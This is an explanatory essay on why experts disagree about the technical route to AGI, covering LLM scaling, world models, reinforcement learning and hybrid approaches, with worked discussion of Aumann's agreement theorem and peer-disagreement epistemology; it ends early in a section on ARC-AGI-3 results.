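# Reasonable Disagreement and Convergence Among Experts on the Technical Path to AGI

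## The competing routes to AGI and what agreement among experts would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware in the hope of building it, yet leading researchers disagree about which technical approach, if any, will get there. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Scaling them means improving them with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) while keeping the basic method. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes LeCun alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies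 are scaling LLMs. Altman saw systems pointing towards AGI "coming into view", and Amodei thought AGI "could come as early as 2026".

Neither side has softened its position since. LeCun left Meta later that year to found a company on a different approach. In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and in an October interview with Fortune he called Amodei "deluded" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). OpenAI, meanwhile, finished another large training run. Its president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years. R&D World contrasted his remarks with those of a long-standing critic.

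### Five routes and their backers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known backers of scaled language models. Such a model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The case for further scaling rests largely on the observation that a model's prediction error $L$ falls roughly as a power of the computing power $C$ used in training, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$. Each doubling of $C$ therefore multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$, however large $C$ already is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that this pattern has held across several orders of magnitude and that its defenders see no principled reason for it to stop. (Language models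 did the primary drafting of that RAND study; its human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) Amodei expects further progress as models that are good at coding and research help to produce their successors. Supporters of scaling object to the rival routes mainly because they lack results. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and that some of the alternatives are still largely theoretical.

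LeCun's route is to build world models, which are learned internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. He thinks text carries too little of what a mind needs to know, and Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* relays his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion text fragments of some 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes, at 2 megabytes a second. The comparison proves little on its own, because it counts bytes rather than information and most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. It does show, though, that LeCun expects the missing knowledge to come from visual input.

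LeCun's proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts the next description. Unlike a generative model, which predicts raw data word by word or pixel by pixel, it does not have to guess at details that do not matter. LeCun wants a second system to act, learn from the consequences and use the world model to try out moves before making them. There is some evidence that this works on a small scale. According to Transformer, a robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before on command. LeCun's company, the Paris-based Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), is trying to get from such short tasks to general ones. Fei-Fei Li founded the startup World Labs to build world models too, though ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical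 AI'* (2026) quotes her calling the phrase one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, advocates learning from experience. In the pure version of this approach, a system learns by trial and error alone, with no human-curated data. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described one way to do this, temporal difference learning, in which the learner corrects its estimate of how well things will go each time the next moment turns out better or worse than expected. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system uses much the same procedure. Advocates of this approach object that an LLM absorbs the products of human learning and then stops learning, because its developers freeze its parameters after training. One objection to the pure version is that it seems to need far more experience than people do. The Transformer article's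 author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes.

The critic in the R&D World article is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours hybrid systems, often called neurosymbolic, that join neural networks to components that handle explicit symbols, facts and rules. "The mind is not one thing", he says, quoting two psychologists, whereas the LLM approach treats intelligence as a single operation, predicting sequences from large amounts of data. He argues that neural networks become unreliable outside the kinds of cases they trained on, a point he traces to his own 1998 work, and that more data has not fixed this despite a quarter-century of promises. The usual reply is that when researchers in the 1970s built diagnostic programs by writing down doctors' rules, the programs left out whatever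 the doctors could not put into words.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, expects AGI to come from algorithms like the brain's. He thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome. People used that one design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. He thinks LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go beyond it. He guesses that the right algorithm would need only something like a single consumer graphics card, even for training, whereas today's developers need a data centre. Some of his readers reply that the cortex already seems to do the same type of thing as an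 LLM, which is to build a large predictive model, so AGI may look like an LLM with some extra parts.

The routes to AGI overlap more than their labels suggest. The companies that scale LLMs already rely on reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. The experts disagree about what LLMs are missing, and about whether developers can add it to an LLM or have to start again.

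Overlap also makes it easy to overstate agreement. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human understanding, and people often cite it in favour of scaling. Sutton has since sent Marcus a message praising his long-running argument about the limits of LLMs. R&D World presents this as a public reversal, which is probably too strong. LLMs get their knowledge from human writing, so someone who distrusts built-in human knowledge could distrust them for the same reason. Sutton and Marcus now agree that LLMs fall short, but they would presumably still spend a research budget in nearly opposite ways.

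### What AI researchers thought in 2025, and what has happened since

The most-quoted figure on how opinion divides comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* is among the sources that repeat it. The society convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers and also surveyed its wider community, which produced 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students, and a little over half were in North America. 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment.

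The result is evidence that scepticism about scaling is not a fringe view, but people often overstate what it shows. The wording covers all current approaches, not just LLMs, and doesn't specify how much a developer can add to an approach before it stops being a current one. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), so the 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people, all with an interest in the topic. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told AFP that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If so, a mostly academic sample would lean sceptical and a poll of staff at those companies would lean optimistic, even if neither group had reasoned badly.

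A majority against scaling is also not a majority for any other route. The AAAI report comes closest to showing support for an alternative in its reasoning section, where 61.8% of respondents estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic. That gives Marcus's view some support, but these respondents had chosen to answer questions about reasoning, and 38.2% put the necessary share at a quarter or less.

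The survey also records opinion from before March 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Sarma and colleagues report scores of about 8% for OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, and 37% for Gemini 3 Pro about a year later. They also cite work by METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own half of the time, where length means the time a human professional would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. By May 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

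Someone who said "unlikely" in early 2025 because they expected progress to stall soon should have revised that view by now. Someone who expected LLMs to keep improving at most things but still lack some essential ability has less reason to, and the two sides read the same test scores differently. Recent gains are also hard to interpret because they came from scale together with much more reinforcement learning and better use of tools. Supporters of scaling will call these additions refinements of the current approach, while sceptics can say they are the extra ingredients they were asking for.

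No one seems to have surveyed the same community on AAAI's question since. The closest survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has run in repeated waves since June 2025. In the eighth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it. Their answers are informative but mostly concern dates.

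### Disagreement about the route, the date and the danger

Experts who disagree about the route to AGI can still forecast similar dates, and they do so more often than public argument suggests. LeCun rejects Amodei's route entirely, yet in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", adding that it could take much longer. Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one or two years. The early end of LeCun's range is only a few years from Amodei's forecast.

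Experts can also change their forecast dates without changing their view of the route to AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast progress through scaling and automated research. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that they moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then sooner again in early 2026, but they appear to have kept the same view of the method.

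People can also agree on a date for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, both on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments; *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) mainly counts those in the top 2% for accuracy. Someone who thinks scaling will lead to AGI but expects long delays could answer 2050, and so could someone who thinks it requires a new algorithm.

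The route to AGI that an expert favours is a surprisingly poor guide to how worried he is about it. LeCun and Byrnes both deny that scaling LLMs will produce AGI. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He holds that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence as such, and that designers will give AI systems specific objectives and guardrails. Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same doubt about LLMs. He argues that if a simple and much more powerful algorithm remains to be discovered, a small group could find it suddenly, on cheap hardware, with little warning to anyone else. His view of the danger is much closer to that of Amodei, who puts the chance of very bad outcomes at 10 to 25%, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez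 Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*.

### Three kinds of agreement

Agreement among experts could mean several things, most obviously that they hold the same belief. For some claim $H$, such as "scaling current methods will produce AGI", two people agree in this sense if they assign it the same probability, $P_A(H) = P_B(H)$. Their opinions converge as these probabilities move closer together. This is harder than it looks, because both people must mean the same thing by $H$. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but he had in mind an AI agent that creates one briefly successful app worth a billion dollars. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound much the same. Differing definitions do not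 explain all disagreement. The RAND study also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Experts who disagree about the route to AGI can still agree on a plan. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may act differently, since a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently. People with different forecasts can also act alike. Defence planners disagree about how probable a given crisis is and prepare for it anyway. In the AAAI survey, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, a priority they could share without agreeing on a route. Someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end and someone who thinks they are two years from AGI could both want independent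 testing of new models, the first to expose their limits and the second to catch dangers. Such an agreement is useful, but it may not survive a test result that only one of them expected.

Closure happens when a research community stops treating a question as open, and hires, funds and publishes accordingly, whether or not the losing side was persuaded. AI researchers have done this before on a closely related question. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple learning machine modelled on neurons. By 1971 most AI researchers had turned to hand-coded rules and the perceptron looked like a dead end, yet every LLM today is a distant descendant of it. Closure therefore doesn't guarantee that the winning side was right.

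The field as a whole is far from agreeing on a route to AGI, but parts of it seem to have settled the question separately. Louis Castricato abandoned his studies at Brown University after more than seven years of working on language models because he thought the fundamental research was over and "now it's just applications". He now runs a startup that builds world models. OpenAI pulled back from Sora, a video generator built on a different technical line, and Brockman has explained that it is very hard to sustain two separate lines when computing power is limited.

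## When rational people must agree and when they may differ

LeCun and Amodei know each other's views on language models, and neither has changed his mind as a result. A well-known theorem implies that two rational people who met a few conditions could not continue to disagree in this way. Economists and philosophers have argued for fifty years about which of those conditions real people fail to meet, and whether failing to meet them is a fault.

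### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now hold different ones.

The two must have a common prior, meaning they would have given every claim the same probability before either saw their separate evidence. Each must revise that prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and must trust the other to do the same and report the result honestly. Their current opinions must also be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. They don't need to have seen the same evidence, or even to know what kind the other has.

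The proof is short. List every state the world might be in. What person A knows divides the list into groups, and A can tell which group contains the actual state but not which member it is. Person B's knowledge divides the same list differently. Now start from the actual state and collect every state A considers possible, then every state B would consider possible in any of those, then A again, until the collection stops growing. Call it $S$. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout $S$. So if A's probability $q_A$ for a claim $H$ is common knowledge, A has that same probability in each of the groups $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that make up $S$, and therefore over $S$ as a whole:

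$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{\sum_j P(H \cap A_j)}{\sum_j P(A_j)} = \frac{\sum_j q_A\,P(A_j)}{\sum_j P(A_j)} = q_A$$

$S$ also consists of whole groups of B's, so the same sum gives $P(H \mid S) = q_B$. Both people use the same $P$, so $P(H \mid S)$ has only one value and $q_A = q_B$.

People have strict common knowledge of very little, because it requires each person to know that the other knows, to know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. But an approximate version of the theorem holds without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists several weaker notions for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible. In one, proposed by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, people believe things about each other with probability at least $p$ instead of knowing them. Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that two people's opinions can then differ by at most $2(1-p)$.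 At $p = 0.95$ that is 10 percentage points, which seems much less than the gap between the leading figures in AI.

The same reasoning rules out betting. In their survey *Agreeing to Disagree*, named after Aumann's paper, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) explain that two people with a common prior, who care only about their average winnings, cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet, because each should treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence against their own view. If two AI researchers bet on AGI to make money, then at least one of the conditions does not hold.

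Agreement about what to do is less certain. Bonanno and Nehring describe a version of the theorem for two detectives from the same police school who work on a murder separately and then tell each other whom they will arrest. If their training obeys a simple consistency rule, they must arrest the same person. But Bonanno and Nehring also give a counterexample by Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum. Suppose detectives learn to arrest the alphabetically first of two remaining suspects, and nobody while all three suspects remain. One detective has cleared suspect C and will arrest A, while the other has no clues and will arrest nobody. Telling each other their plans changes nothing, because the second detective can't tell from the plan to arrest A whether the first cleared B or C.

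### How talking produces agreement

Aumann proved that common knowledge of different opinions is impossible, but he only sketched how people would get to common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who look back on this period in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), studied two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their current probability, with each revising after every announcement. By 1982 they had proved that if the number of possible states is finite, the two reach agreement in a finite number of turns, because each announcement that tells the listener something new rules out some of those states.

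One of their examples has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. A knows only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the actual state. B knows only which of the groups {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. The claim they are discussing is true in states 3 and 4, and the actual state is 1. A therefore thinks the claim has a 1 in 3 chance of being true, while B thinks it has a 2 in 4 chance.

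| Turn | Announcement | States ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | A would have said 0 |
| 2 | B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | With 7 and 8 gone, B would have said 0 |
| 3 | A: 1/3 again | 4 | With 5 and 6 gone, A would have been certain and said 1 |
| 4 | B: 1/3 | None | B now has only 1, 2 and 3 left, as A does |

The listener learns nothing new from either of the first two announcements. A knows the state is 1, 2 or 3, and can work out that B will say 1/2. B can work out that A will say 1/3, since A would say that in state 4 too. So each knows the other's opinion before anyone speaks, yet they still differ. Their opinions are not common knowledge, because B thinks the state might be 4. In state 4, A would think it might be 5 or 6, and in those states B would give the claim a probability of zero. So as far as B can tell, A may not know B's opinion. Once B has said 1/2, B knows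 that A knows it, and A's next answer becomes informative. When A says 1/3 again, B learns that the state is not 4, though an onlooker might take the repetition for stubbornness.

The example is easy partly because each person knows exactly what the other can observe. Aumann's illustration shows what happens when they don't. Two people toss a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If one person announces 2/3 and the other 1/3, and both know that each saw one toss, they settle at 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may at first lean towards their own figure, and they would need more rounds of announcements to settle. Similarly, we can't tell how much evidence is behind an AI researcher's "70% by 2030" from the number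 alone.

Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists both give a hypothesis a 75% chance of being true, then run different experiments. One moves to 86% and the other to 71%. They exchange estimates, revise to 78% and 88%, exchange again and agree on 78%. Every step is rational, but the hypothesis is false, so they end slightly further from the truth than they started.

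People who agree may also lack information they could easily have shared. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong post named after the 1982 paper it reviews, describes Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, each thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that the dice match. This is common knowledge, so exchanging these estimates would teach them nothing. But if Alice said she rolled a six, Bob would know whether the dice match.

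### How much talk agreement takes

The obvious way out of the theorem is to suppose that the conversation would take far too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected this and set out to prove it, but found the opposite. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two people with a common prior will agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after exchanging on the order of

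$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. With both tolerances set at 0.1 that is about 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor, and two bits per message are enough. The amount each person knows doesn't appear in the formula. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students, gives the idea of the proof. While the two are likely to be at least $\varepsilon$ apart, the next message is likely to shift one estimate by about $\varepsilon$. Estimates have to stay between 0 and 1, so they cannot go on making jumps of that size for long.

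For $N$ people who pass messages through a network, the bound is on the order of $Nd^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, where $d$ is the largest number of links between any two of them. A field of 100 researchers, none more than three links apart, would need around 900,000 messages at the same tolerances, or 9,000 each. This is still much less communication than telling each other everything they know. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends this kind of bound to people estimating several quantities at once.

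Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. To learn from B's number, A has to work out what number B would have announced in every other state of the world. Aaronson gives a method that approximates this, but its number of steps grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. When both tolerances are 0.1, that exponent is about a billion, and he concedes that the method is impractical. The LessWrong reviewer describes how a person gets stuck: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing". People in that position do better to share their evidence instead.

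Easy agreement may not be worth much in any case. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), people with different information tell each other which action they think is best until they agree. This can take arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that need little communication. The value of the action they settle on can also fall exponentially as the communication a problem needs increases. Aaronson asked only how fast people come to agree and set aside whether they are right.

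His work does supply a test for whether a real dispute resembles a rational exchange. If two people have a common prior and trust each other, neither can predict which way their next disagreement will go. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks 90%. Most people in Alice's place would expect him to move to 10 or 15%. Under those conditions, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, perhaps to 85% or 95%, because her figure already takes his into account. Aaronson says mathematicians at a blackboard behave like this, and have often swapped sides five minutes into an argument. The dispute over routes to AGI fails the test badly, since anyone could have predicted that LeCun would call language models a dead end in his next interview.

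Predictable stubbornness doesn't quite prove irrationality, however. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational one, as long as nobody claims complete certainty while someone else disagrees. Two people could repeat 3/4 and 1/4 to each other any finite number of times and then suddenly agree. But this possibility matters less than it seems to, because it depends on specially constructed starting beliefs. In one of the paper's tables, the speakers say 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 and then agree on 3/4. By my reckoning, this happens in only one cell, which has a probability of about 1% under the shared prior. Aaronson's bound implies that longer standoffs are even less likely. A common prior and full trust are therefore a poor explanation for a field's decades-long deadlock.

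### Different starting points

Most critics of the theorem have gone after the common prior. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds, where the new odds are the old odds times the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Two people can see the same evidence, agree on its strength and move in the same direction, yet end up further apart. Evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds of the claim by four. Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, moves to 4 to 19, or about 17%. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 63.

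More evidence would bring them closer again. After four independent pieces of that strength, they would be at 99.6% and 93%. Differing priors therefore matter most while evidence is weak. The evidence about which route will reach AGI is still weak because no route has got there. The calculation also assumes that both people accept the figure of 4 to 1, which experts on AI often would not.

Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi on whether rational people may have different priors. Harsanyi held that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for differing. Aumann was less sure. He pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly, which one might take as evidence against Harsanyi. But he thought this evidence inconclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic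 bias.

Aaronson defends Harsanyi's side by asking what made the priors differ. If it was a choice of career, then the two had the same prior before that choice, and only their experience differed afterward. The same argument applies to differences that began in childhood or even with genes. Someone who traces their prior to their genes has to explain why they trust an opinion they would have rejected if born with different DNA.

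The economist Robin Hanson made the argument precise in "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes" (2006). He supposes that people have beliefs about how they got their priors, which he calls pre-priors. Suppose two AI researchers began with the same outlook, but by luck one joined a group where bigger models kept working and the other trained under a supervisor who distrusted neural networks. They share the evidence each has seen, and their outlooks still differ. If both accept that the remaining difference is due to luck, and that the luck had nothing to do with whether scaling works, neither has grounds for preferring their own outlook. To keep their own, a researcher must believe that their prior is connected to the facts in a way that the other's is not. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

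The natural reply to Hanson is that the laws of probability don't require anyone to have a pre-prior, or to share one. If pre-priors can differ too, the argument starts again one level up. I think this reply is logically sound, but Hanson's challenge still matters in practice, because an expert who can't say why their prior should have anything to do with the truth has a weak case for keeping it.

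"Are Disagreements Honest?", by Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen, reaches a harsher conclusion, that most disagreements are dishonest by people's own standards, mostly through self-deception rather than lying. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, they argue that merely knowing someone's opinion gives you "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They think people who disagree disregard this summary because each assumes, as part of their prior, that they reason better than others. Aaronson cites a study in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson argue that this self-flattery violates people's own standards because they condemn it in others.

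The weak point is that some people are better judges of some questions, and they are entitled to notice it. Cowen and Hanson could answer that nearly everyone thinks they are in that group. A feeling of superior insight is therefore worthless as evidence, but a track record that other people can check could still count.

### What to do when an equal disagrees

Philosophers study a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are epistemic peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and about equally good at judging the question. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their own answers and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

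Adam Elga turned this into a general rule in "Reflection and Disagreement", also from 2007. Before hearing the other person's answer, you estimate the probability that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. If you then do disagree, your confidence that you are right should equal that estimate. It is one half for a peer, which is why philosophers call this the equal weight view, and lower for someone you consider a better judge.

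Elga himself raised the worry that his view would leave people with no firm opinions on anything controversial. He answered that people in messy disputes seldom count their opponents as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about a dozen connected moral questions too, so each already thinks the other has been wrong a dozen times. The dispute over AGI has the same shape. Marcus and Altman differ about what language models understand, how well they generalize and what test scores measure, so each has plenty of reasons to doubt the other's judgment. (And an expert whom Elga's rule does push to 50% can carry on working on the same route, because working on an idea doesn't require believing it.)

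I find this answer uncomfortable, since the more thoroughly two people disagree, the easier it is for each to ignore the other. Christensen prevents this by requiring that your reasons for discounting someone be independent of the reasoning you two are disputing. You could discount someone for a poor forecasting record on questions you both accepted in advance, but not because you think he is wrong about language models.

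Thomas Kelly has the strongest objection to equal weight. Suppose the evidence on some question supports a probability of 20%. Two peers both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They meet, split the difference and settle on 80%. If following equal weight is enough to make their opinion rational, 80% is now rational for them, although neither had any good reason to go above 20%. Christensen replies that equal weight only covers how to respond to the disagreement. Someone can respond correctly and still hold an unreasonable opinion because they misread the evidence beforehand.

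Kelly's own position, the total evidence view of 2010, is that a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and the evidence about who believes what. If A read the original evidence correctly and B didn't, both should revise their opinions, but B should revise more. Kelly also accepts that other people's opinions count for more as their number grows, and that with enough independent peers on one side, their opinions outweigh anyone's own reading of the original evidence. In the AAAI survey, the opinions of the 76% of respondents who doubted scaling carry a lot of weight if they formed them independently, but much less if they took them from the same few critics.

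The trouble with Kelly's view is that nobody can tell by introspection whether they read the evidence correctly. LeCun and Amodei would both claim that they had. A defender of Kelly can reply that a good reasoner's conclusion is no less justified when bad reasoners also feel they are reasoning well. A sober driver can know that he is fit to drive even though drunk drivers often believe the same thing about themselves. This reply seems right about who is justified, but it gives the two drivers little guidance. In practice, someone following Kelly in a dispute between real peers would probably end up giving both views close to equal weight.

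### Averaging opinions and pooling evidence

Splitting the difference makes sense for the restaurant bill because the friends had the same figures and at least one made a mistake, but it is the wrong method when people have different evidence.

Suppose A and B both start from even odds. A finds evidence that favours a claim 4 to 1, and moves to 80%. B finds independent evidence that favours the opposite 2 to 1, and moves to 33%. The average of their opinions is 57%. If they put their evidence together instead, the strengths multiply:

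$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{1}$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. Averaging gives the wrong answer because it doesn't account for how much evidence supports each opinion, and A's evidence was stronger than B's.

The two methods can give different answers even when people already agree. In another of the LessWrong reviewer's examples, a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Averaging their figures would leave them at 90%, which is correct only if they saw the same toss. If they saw different tosses, they should be about 99% sure. Since they don't know, each should move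 to about 94% after hearing the other's figure.

How to combine two experts' forecasts depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Researchers who support scaling have mostly read the same published results, so agreement among ten of them should not count as ten separate confirmations. An expert who has spent time in a robotics laboratory and one who has watched a large training run might have quite different evidence, and averaging their forecasts would waste some of it.

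### Whether the same evidence permits two opinions

The equal weight and total evidence views both concern what a person should do on finding that someone else disagrees. An older, underlying question is whether one body of evidence can support two different opinions at all. Roger White argued in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) that it cannot, and that for any evidence and any claim, only one attitude is rational. Philosophers call this view uniqueness and its opponents permissivists. Harsanyi's view of priors is much the same claim stated in terms of probability, so anyone who rejects uniqueness can probably also reject the common prior.

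White's main argument is that if the evidence permitted both the belief that scaling will reach AGI and the belief that it won't, holding either one would be arbitrary. Someone who took a pill that instilled one of the two beliefs at random would end up with a permitted belief, just as they would after a year of reading the literature. Taking a random pill is clearly no way to find the truth, so White concludes that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

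Miriam Schoenfield answered him in "Permission to Believe" (2014). She thinks people differ in their epistemic standards, their ways of getting from evidence to opinion. One person may care more about simplicity and another about fit with past cases. Each thinks their own standards are the most likely to lead to true beliefs, so the choice doesn't seem arbitrary to them. The pill looks bad to them because it might give them a belief that is probably false by their own standards. On this view, LeCun and Amodei could disagree on identical evidence and both be rational, and each could coherently think the other mistaken.

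One difficulty is that people's standards for judging evidence may depend on accidents such as where they studied. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that Oxford-trained philosophers tended to accept and Harvard-trained ones tended to reject. He suspected that he would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. An AI researcher could similarly suspect that they would hold different views if they had had a different doctoral supervisor. Schoenfield replies that if the evidence permits both opinions, learning that an accident led you to one of them is no sign that you made an error. Besides, no check of one's standards can be neutral, because any check has to use some standards. Hanson would presumably answer that this is just a refusal to look at the origins of one's prior.

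Uniqueness has its own difficulty, since nobody can state the rule that takes evidence to the single right opinion. The oldest candidate is to treat all possibilities as equally likely before any evidence comes in, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Scaling gets a 50% chance of leading to AGI if the possibilities are "scaling gets there" and "it doesn't", and 20% if they are the five routes that researchers are now pursuing. A defender of uniqueness can reply that people often follow rules they can't state, such as the grammar of their language. That shows such a rule is possible, but it doesn't give two experts who disagree a way to find out which of them is breaking it.

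Philosophers haven't settled whether the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, but the answer may matter less than they suggest. Permissivists, who think it can, accept that evidence rules out some opinions. Someone in 2026 who still expected language models to stall at their 2024 level would be wrong by anybody's standards. Supporters of uniqueness, who disagree, can excuse people who honestly cannot identify the right answer.

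### Conditions under which experts on AGI may keep differing

Experts may reasonably hold on to different views about the route to AGI, even after long and civil argument, if at least one of these is true:

- They have seen different evidence and have not been able to exchange it, for instance because a company owns some of it.
- They began with different priors, each can explain why theirs should have some connection to the truth, and the evidence they share is still too weak to bring them together.
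- They weigh the same results by different standards, and each set of standards has done tolerably well on questions that now have answers.
- Each has grounds for doubting the other's judgment that don't depend on the point in dispute, such as a record of failed forecasts.
- Neither can tell whether the other is being candid, as when one of them is raising money on the strength of the view.

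## Why experts draw different conclusions from the same AI results

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which gave everyone arguing about AGI the same results to look at. Some of the most striking came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody seriously disputes the scores, but people drew very different conclusions from them for several reasons. More argument or better data would remove only some of these reasons.

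### Two scores for one model

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes turn-based games in which a player must explore an unfamiliar environment and infer the goal without instructions. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with those people, so it gains little by trying everything.

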